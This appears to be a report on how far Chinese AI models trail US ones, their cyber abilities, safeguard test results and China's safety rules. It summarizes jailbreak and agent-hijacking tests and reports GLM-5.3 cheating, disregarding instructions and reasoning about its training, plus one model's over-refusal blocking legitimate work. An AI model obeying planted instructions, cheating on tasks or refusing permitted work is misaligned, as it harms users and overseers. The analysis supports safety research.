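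The finding that worried Congress most came from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and limited it to trusted defenders because of this ability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified. But CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute had all found unusual cyber ability in GLM-5.3, and Z.ai had warned about it too.

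In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party drew the broader conclusion that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, especially cybersecurity. Their conclusion is reasonable for this one skill, since only about four months passed between Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview and Z.ai announcing GLM-5.3.

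But the research group Epoch AI reached a different figure for the same model, using an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Counting back from its August release, that would put it level with American models from before Mythos Preview. A model can match a leading model at building attacks and still be weaker across the rest of cybersecurity. Skill at building attacks may be what matters to an official defending a power grid, but it is a poor basis for estimating China's overall position in AI.

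### Why other estimates differ

UK AISI also tested Chinese models separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared models on 70 of the institute's own cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on the simulated network. It estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025.

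| Estimate by | Chinese model | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five subject areas | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four subject areas | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | 70 cyber tasks | About 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 cyber tasks | About 4 |
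| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

CAISI and DeepSeek assessed V4 Pro in the same season but reached very different figures, and the choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, using a suite that also included harder and less public tests. The figures could differ even if all of DeepSeek's scores are accurate, because a developer can leave out the tests on which its model does badly.

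Testers also measure different skills under the same name. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in June two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Finding a flaw is easier than building an attack that uses it. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build such attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent.

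Those two ExploitBench scores also show why a short lag can come with a large difference in ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had observed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from February, before those jumps, so it was only four months behind but much less capable than the leaders. If Chinese developers had taken a year to match the April models, the lag would have grown to a year even if they had kept improving.

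The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. It is usually shorter right after a big Chinese release than right after a big American one.

Other analysts give only broad estimates. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese AI 3 to 12 months behind, according to a Chinese translation of its 2026 report. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects the lag to reach as much as nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, the lag could grow quickly once American companies cut off access.

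Some sources report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record." But Stanford's AI Index for 2025 had already reported a gap of 1.7 percent for February 2025, based on a website where users vote for the better of two answers, so the two figures presumably come from different measures. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise, and a gap of a few percent could represent a few weeks' work or most of a year's.

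### Criticisms of the tests

Outsiders cannot fully check CAISI's results because PortBench, which contributed to the low estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, is private. As of May, CAISI had promised a detailed description of it but not yet published one. CAISI says it committed to the V4 Pro benchmarks before seeing the results. This partly addresses the concern that it chose tests that suited American models, though the original choice could still have been biased.

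UK AISI's separate tests are more reassuring. It used its own set of cyber tasks and, like the US institute, found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. A Chinese official may not accept this as independent confirmation, because the two governments are allies and their institutes work together, but that doubt doesn't apply to the benchmarks that anyone can run.

Cost comparisons are easier to dispute. In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American model that did similar work for 35 percent less on average. But in May 2026, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini after ruling out American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token (a small piece of text).

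That rule excluded the expensive American models that many customers were using. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which performed similarly on AISI's 70 cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. A company choosing between V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 would therefore see a very large difference in price, though it might see little difference between V4 Pro and a small American model.

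CAISI's first report was also openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The headline included the words "shortcomings and risks." Lutnick's department runs the export controls on AI chips, so it had an interest in how the public saw Chinese competition.

CAISI's 2026 reports are more measured. They described V4 Pro as more cost-efficient than other models of similar ability, and GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI also began to publish margins of error and to discuss developers' own claims alongside its results. An agency that wanted only to belittle Chinese models would be unlikely to publish such favorable findings, though these changes don't prove that CAISI is neutral.

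### Unreleased models and internal use

All these estimates cover only models that testers could obtain. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before outsiders could download it, and they knew about the delay only because the company announced it. A developer could keep a stronger model private for months without saying so. American companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the lag between the best models in each country could be longer or shorter than the published estimates.

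The problem would get worse if Beijing restricted foreign access to its most advanced models, which it has reportedly considered. CAISI would then test only the models China chose to export. The published lag would grow even if Chinese research had not slowed, and an American official who relied on it might think the country could safely pause when it could not.

GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date. The model's ability to build attacks more than doubled in two months. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after the first and usually largest stage. Satellite monitoring for new data centers would not have detected this improvement.

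Testers also cannot see how a company uses its own models. CAISI can measure how well GLM-5.2 rewrites a program under a fixed limit on text, but not how many of Z.ai's engineers rely on the model, how many copies they run at once, or whether it speeds up their research. UK AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Z.ai has a strong incentive to make that effort, and it can use far more computing power on a problem than CAISI allows in a test.

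## What tests of safeguards say about Chinese developers

American, British and independent testers have found that several leading Chinese models will help with attacks that American models refuse to help with. Because a developer has to decide to build safeguards, weak ones can look like a sign that a Chinese company, or the government above it, doesn't care about catastrophic risk, but the tests are much weaker evidence of the reasons for weak safeguards than of how the models behave.

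### What the testers measure

The simplest test is to ask a model for something harmful in plain words and count how often it complies. Testers also count how often it complies when such requests are put inside a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat refusals. Another test is for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. In what NIST calls agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads, and testers count how often the agent follows them.

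A hijacked agent mostly endangers the customer who runs it, so a company has a commercial reason to prevent hijacking. This is true even if the company ignores the danger to the public from a model that complies with harmful requests, such as requests for help with pathogens.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025, the security firm Enkrypt AI got DeepSeek's R1 to produce harmful content in 45 percent of its tests, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Axios cautioned that people can jailbreak American models too.

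That September, CAISI found that the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. CAISI's announcement doesn't give the rates behind the "12 times" figure, which could be 1 and 12 percent or 8 and 96 percent.

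DeepSeek's next major model did no better against jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organization FAR.AI, tested V4 Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but 98 to 100 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded in each subject. One jailbreak, already public and written for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked unchanged.

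### Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried to hijack it with 31 publicly known attacks, planted in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. CAISI then had an automated system search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. Developers can train a model against public attacks, so the tailored attacks are probably a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

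GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how openly harmful the task was. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws with no overtly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct, so some may have been useless.

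The contrast was even starker in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Refusing that much can also block legitimate work, which is why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its break-in.

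UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive cyber operations. The American models had their outer safeguards off, so the results don't show how Kimi K3's refusals compare with those of the public versions of those models.

Z.ai announced new safeguards in GLM-5.3 against malicious requests and restricted sensitive attack-building features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The weights it later released offered little protection. Irregular found that the model refused none of its 13 attack scenarios, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the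 time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks, but Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

Testers have also looked at how GLM-5.3 behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Irregular told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a study for the safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect later training. Their best guess is that this reasoning came from the model's efforts to earn reward during training. If so, it would be poor evidence of what Z.ai wanted.

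### Other explanations for weak safeguards

It is fair to describe the DeepSeek models CAISI tested as easier to subvert, but a developer that worries about misuse could still produce such models. Some people judged Chinese AI in general by these results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one reaction that they confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models are "easier to subvert."

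Part of the difference comes from how CAISI runs its safeguard tests. It tests GLM-5.2 without added filters but tests the American models with their usual public filters. The comparison is sensible for estimating what a criminal could do, since a criminal can also download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters. It is a less fair measure of how careful the developers are, because an American company's filter may block a request that its model would have answered.

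However, missing filters can't explain DeepSeek's 2026 results, because Struppek and colleagues tested its official service. Nearly all their attacks worked. A similar test of Z.ai's service would help show how much of GLM-5.2's poor biology result was due to missing filters.

Open release also gives developers less reason to work on refusals, since users can remove them. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after releasing it. A careful company might decide that refusals aren't worth the effort and try to keep dangerous material out of the training data instead.

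But refusals still stop people who don't know how to remove them, and an open-weight model can refuse reliably. The American models CAISI tested in 2025 included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight, like DeepSeek's models. Under public jailbreaks, the American models complied with 5 to 12 percent of harmful requests and DeepSeek's with 95 to 100 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. If gpt-oss was in that comparison, open weights alone can't explain the difference.

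Openness is also a weaker excuse when a company deliberately makes its model better at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai added training that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The training had a good purpose, since defenders also need to find flaws, but Z.ai released the weights knowing that anyone could remove the safeguards.

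A small company may also lack the staff and money for safety work. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. But investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could probably have raised the money to hire more safety staff. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows that China also has researchers who know how to study these risks. A staff shortage is an especially poor excuse for DeepSeek's failure to block the old jailbreak, which other people had already found and published.

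Commercial haste is harder to distinguish from indifference. If Z.ai cut short its safeguard work to release GLM-5.3 within two months of GLM-5.2, it put speed ahead of preventing misuse. Its managers might still welcome a rule that slowed every company equally, because each company would then lose less by being careful.

Chinese developers may also focus on what their own government checks. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Some of this could come from the Chinese text they were trained on, but a company that needs a license from the internet regulator has good reason to work on how its models answer political questions before how they answer biology questions.

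This last explanation is more informative about Beijing than the others. A government that can make companies control their models' output on politics could presumably also make them block more questions about pathogens. Indifference might explain why officials have not done so, but they might also doubt the danger or expect the police to deal with misuse.

In the worked example, the chance that Beijing is serious starts at 0.4. Suppose a serious government would tolerate safeguards this weak with probability 0.7, and an indifferent one with probability 0.9. Finding such weak safeguards then lowers the chance to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.54), or about 0.34, and hedging is still the best choice. The United States should race if the chance falls below 0.25, but for that to happen, a serious government would have to be less than half as likely as an indifferent one to tolerate these safeguards. That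 assumption seems too strong, because even a serious government might leave its companies alone until it had a deal.

### What improved between 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's 94 percent in 2025 and GLM-5.2's refusals in 2026 are results for different companies' models, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily show rapid progress. DeepSeek's V4 Pro still failed almost every time under attack in May 2026, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested that year. The improvement may therefore be Z.ai's alone. It may also not have lasted, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. But their attacks differed from CAISI's, so GLM-5.3 isn't necessarily weaker than GLM-5.2.

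If Z.ai did improve its safeguards, it may have had reasons other than concern about catastrophe. Customers who let an agent read their email want it to resist hijacking, and GLM-5.2's best result was on hijacking. It did worse on biology, where most of the people at risk are not Z.ai's customers. A company worried mainly about engineered pathogens would probably have put more work into refusing biology questions, although GLM-5.2 did refuse more of them than other Chinese models.

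Z.ai may also have trained some refusals into GLM-5.2 unintentionally. Graphistry suggested that the model "may be" a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on those models' answers, it could have learned some of their refusals too. Graphistry's suggestion is unproven, and it fits poorly with the biology results, in which GLM-5.2 answered far more questions than the American models did.

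Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is better evidence of its motives than a refusal rate, because the company chose to wait. But it probably lost little by waiting. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that customers could already pay to use the model through subscriptions and Z.ai's online service, and that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, put lasting limits on who can use their models that are most capable of building attacks.

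The delay would be much more informative if outsiders knew what Z.ai learned from it. If its testers found that the safeguards were easy to defeat and the company released the weights anyway, that would be strong evidence that it put the release ahead of the risk. If they found nothing wrong, the testing may have been poor. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on 16 capability benchmarks but no results from tests of the safeguards.

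## What public records show about Chinese AI development and safety practice

Chinese developers publish few results from their own safety tests, so outsiders who want to know how carefully a company works turn to other public material, such as regulations, technical reports, share prospectuses and satellite images. These sources give a good picture of China's rules and a rough one of a developer's computing power, but much less information about whether anyone tested a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

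### Reading Chinese documents

Translating public Chinese sources is the cheapest way to learn about Chinese AI, yet Americans still neglect it. *Nathan Goes to China*, a series from the podcast Cognitive Revolution, describes a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read American discussions of AI safety and report on them daily. When a safety institute opened at one of China's top universities, no American outlet covered it.

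Even a good translation can mislead, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who reports on a model's *anquan* may mean leaked passwords, banned political content or help with making a pathogen. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, translates the word as "safety/security" throughout.

Official statements also conflict. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the foreign ministry called an American proposal to slow down "fearmongering" in the same month that the state security minister's essay on AI risks appeared. Neither statement binds a company, so a rule with penalties is better evidence of what the government wants.

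*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. A governance framework from TC260, a national standards committee, also lists help with weapons of mass destruction and uncontrolled self-replication by AI models as risks. The paper infers from these documents that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. The framework partly supports this inference because it names those dangers. The emergency plan supports it less, because governments also plan for incidents that kill nobody, and a large data leak could count as an AI security incident.

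Procurement notices show what the state is buying. Researchers at CSET found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. These notices can reveal that an army unit uses a particular company's model. They are much less useful for studying DeepSeek or Moonshot, because private companies can buy chips without publishing a tender. China can also close public sources. Its largest academic database restricted foreign access to some of its collections in 2023.

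A patent application shows that a company thought a method worth protecting, but the Chinese patent office normally publishes it 18 months after filing, by which time the company may have released several newer models. Job advertisements are more current. If Z.ai advertised for a biologist to check whether its models help people make pathogens, that would be good evidence that it was at least planning such tests. The lack of such an advertisement would be only weak evidence that it wasn't, since Z.ai could reassign its own staff or hire a contractor. An advertisement for an *anquan* ("safety" or "security") engineer is harder to interpret, because the job could be filtering political content.

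Employees sometimes write more frankly than their companies do. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level programs that run DeepSeek's calculations on chips. Liu expected AI to match his work within a year. He carried on because he believed other companies would build such systems anyway, and he felt he had no choice but to join the arms race. He also broke off a remark about communism because he worried that the censors would block it. One engineer's post is decent evidence that people inside DeepSeek feel they are in a race, but it doesn't show the company's policy, let alone Beijing's.

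### Estimating DeepSeek's computing power

Public records are most useful for answering quantitative questions, such as how much computing power DeepSeek has. No single record gives the number, so analysts compare several.

DeepSeek's own technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives a figure for one training run. The company wrote that it used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, of which 2.66 million went on the main training stage. Outsiders can check this with a standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model:

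$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For V3 these were 37 billion and 14.8 trillion:

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Spread over 2.66 million chip-hours, that comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is about a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its speed in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for much of the work. Good engineers can reach this speed, so the reported figure is believable.

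The training cost in DeepSeek's V3 report covers only the final run and explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. The report also doesn't give the company's total stock of chips. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a California research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the 2,048 it had used for V3, or about 24 times as many. If that many chips worked together as efficiently as the 2,048 did, they could repeat V3's main training stage in a little over two days.

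A share prospectus can narrow a range like this. Hong Kong law lets investors sue over untrue statements in a prospectus, and the people responsible can go to prison, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release. Z.ai had to meet this standard when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Suppose a prospectus showed that a company had spent $200 million in a year on rented computing. That would pay for about 11,400 chips running around the clock at $2 per chip-hour, but only 7,600 at $3. An analyst would therefore also need to know the price and the type of chip.

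Private companies don't have to publish such accounts, and DeepSeek was private when it built V3. Legal liability also does less to ensure disclosure about safety than about finances. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks to the share price, such as fines and sanctions, but a company could leave out its pathogen tests without misleading anyone about its profits.

Satellite images are more useful for studying companies that run their own data centers. Analysts can estimate a site's power supply from its substation and cooling equipment. A 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, or 50,000 if each needed 2 kilowatts. But the building may be half empty, and neither images nor electricity records show who is using the chips. For example, a cloud company might rent halls in the same building to DeepSeek and a bank.

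Chip supply estimates put an upper limit on China's total stock of AI chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) examined Huawei's stockpile of unpackaged processors and its supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and identified memory as the bottleneck. If Huawei had processors for a million chips but memory for only 400,000, for example, it could complete only 400,000. Huawei's output would still be a poor guide to DeepSeek's stock, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other leading Chinese developers rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

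*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the number of chips China could concentrate on one developer matters more than the national total. It estimates that China has enough chips to match an American training run on 100,000 chips, and possibly enough to keep up as American clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000. On current trends, a single model could need millions by 2030, which would be much harder for China to supply. To judge whether Beijing could mount one very large secret training run, American officials should therefore care less about the size of the national stock than about whether anyone is pooling it.

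None of these methods shows how a company divides its chips between training new models, serving customers and testing for danger.

### What companies disclose about safety

SemiAnalysis also checked how often Chinese companies publish safety results, reviewing 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the specific model, and nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story on the count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, which leaves 13 that presumably came with some safety information but no matching result.

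The percentages count every release equally. Chinese developers often release a model in many sizes, and a small one from 2021 posed little danger whether or not anyone tested it. The nine results at launch would be less worrying if they covered the strongest models of 2026 than if they covered minor ones. A count of Chinese releases also can't show whether American companies do better.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese and US companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and replies to a 35-question survey. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− and DeepSeek failed. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition.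 xAI from the United States and Mistral from France also failed.

| Area | What the experts judged | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, and outside checks on them | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents, military use | C− | C− | D− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | Published plans for finding and handling severe risks | D− | D− | F | B− |
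| Existential safety | Strategy, controls and research for extreme risks | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | F | D− | F | B |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and policy | D | D | D− | B+ |
| Overall | | D− | D− | F | C+ |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where outsiders can gather much of the evidence by running the models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta in this area. The Chinese companies did much worse on risk assessment, where the experts relied mostly on what companies chose to disclose. This pattern would fit Chinese developers doing more safety work than they disclose, but it would also fit companies that train their models to behave well on benchmarks and never test for dangerous abilities. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice,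 and that it has to take official company reports as true.

Some of the indicators also suit Western companies better. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, such as reporting to a process run by the G7, signing a European code of practice, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence or answering the institute's survey. China isn't in the G7, and a Chinese company can be careful without doing any of these things. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each area, and the panel included the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi.

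None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework. The index attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than company leadership, and calls leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity." It credits Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and with having some ability to respond to incidents and some protection against threats from models used internally. It also credits Alibaba with relatively open disclosure of its models' tendency to misbehave.

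Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) viewed the same regulation more favorably. They commended its binding requirements for content labels and incident reports, along with voluntary national standards for managing risk, and thought these gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. That assessment is fair but limited, because a company could meet the labeling and reporting requirements and still release a model that gives useful advice on pathogens.

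### Tests by Chinese institutes

CAICT, the state research academy, has published more test results than one would expect from its low profile abroad. In July 2025 it rated the risk of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The tests covered models for writing code, so they are much more relevant to cybersecurity than to pathogens.

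Most of CAICT's results are anonymous. It reported, for example, that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200 percent more often, or three times as often, when testers tried to induce it. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 30 percent to 90 percent. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1, reporting that a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found sensitive material in 6 percent of the model's reasoning. CAICT invites companies to register for its tests, and anonymity may help persuade them to take part, but it also keeps customers and foreign governments from learning whose model failed.

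These tests are also easy to miss. In 2025 Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found that the developers of two had apparently stopped updating them, in December 2023 and January 2024. CAICT still released results every quarter, but Ding thought it had narrowed its tests. The first round, in April 2024, had included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity, while the latest he had seen covered only hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Ding reads Chinese and was looking for this kind of evidence, but he had missed a round of government coding tests. He withdrew his judgment after finding them in a 40-page CAICT report.

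CAICT planned another round of tests for June and July 2026, with certificates for participating companies. One new test measures how independently an AI system can write code. Chinese authorities had also started to build a state-led safety benchmark by July, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions only concerns about data leaks and hallucinations, which are far less severe than catastrophic risks.

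In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. For each danger, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* notes how closely the results resemble those of Western laboratories.

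Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese AI safety papers in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In 2023 there were only a couple a month. The host of Cognitive Revolution estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries now produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. But most of the Chinese research groups are at universities, so the papers are poor evidence of what DeepSeek does just before a launch.

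CnAISDA, which launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Members such as CAICT publish tests under their own names, so a search for Chinese government tests that covered only CnAISDA's own reports would underestimate how much testing goes on in China.

### Rules and enforcement

China has binding rules on generative AI, and the state checks whether companies obey them. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to assess the safety of a generative AI service and file it with the regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications or functions, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026). China also has a separate public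 registry of algorithms, which has no US equivalent. ChinAI reports that an analyst at the consultancy Trivium found 3,739 generative AI tools in it.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a standard used in the safety assessment, calls for companies to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and to check that it refuses at least 95 percent of them. Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing or personal rights. The filing rules apply only to services for the public in China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without filing it.

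Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that frontier regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government." If companies report promptly, officials may know about dangers that never become public, but the system has little else to rely on if they don't.

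Enforcement focuses on content. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration launched a campaign that covered, among others, companies that had failed to file or register their models, according to 法商实验室's *D@ta｜中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). By September, officials had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, and Xinhua's account does not mention pathogens or loss of control.

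The police look at companies' systems more closely. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that measures in effect since October 1, 2026, extended police inspection powers to corporate data processing, and that some of the checks cover algorithm safety. On December 6, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau published findings from its 2026 inspections of filed models and services. More than 60 percent of the companies had problems with their training data, and over 200 AI services had not implemented a required cybersecurity scheme, according to the technology site IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

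The cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security warned that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a model is safe, according to 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau said companies commonly bought security equipment and left it unused, or announced rules and ignored them. It said most had focused their safeguards on reducing wrong statements in model outputs, and had little verifiable control over how people used the models' outputs and data.

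These findings are fairly credible because they embarrass companies that the state had already let into the market. But the police had just gained new powers and had a reason to show that those powers were needed. Faisal reports that the bureau also named no companies, announced no penalties and didn't say how many companies it had inspected. Without that total, outsiders can't tell how many companies "over 60 percent" represents.

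The inspections bear on whether Beijing could enforce a deal with the United States, which was an important question in the worked example. Police entered AI companies, examined their systems and found violations, so the state already has the kind of access it would need to enforce a limit on training. Yet more than 200 services had ignored a mandatory scheme until they were checked. A promise from Beijing to limit training would be worth little without inspections aimed at training, and the police haven't reported any.

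### Whether silence means no testing

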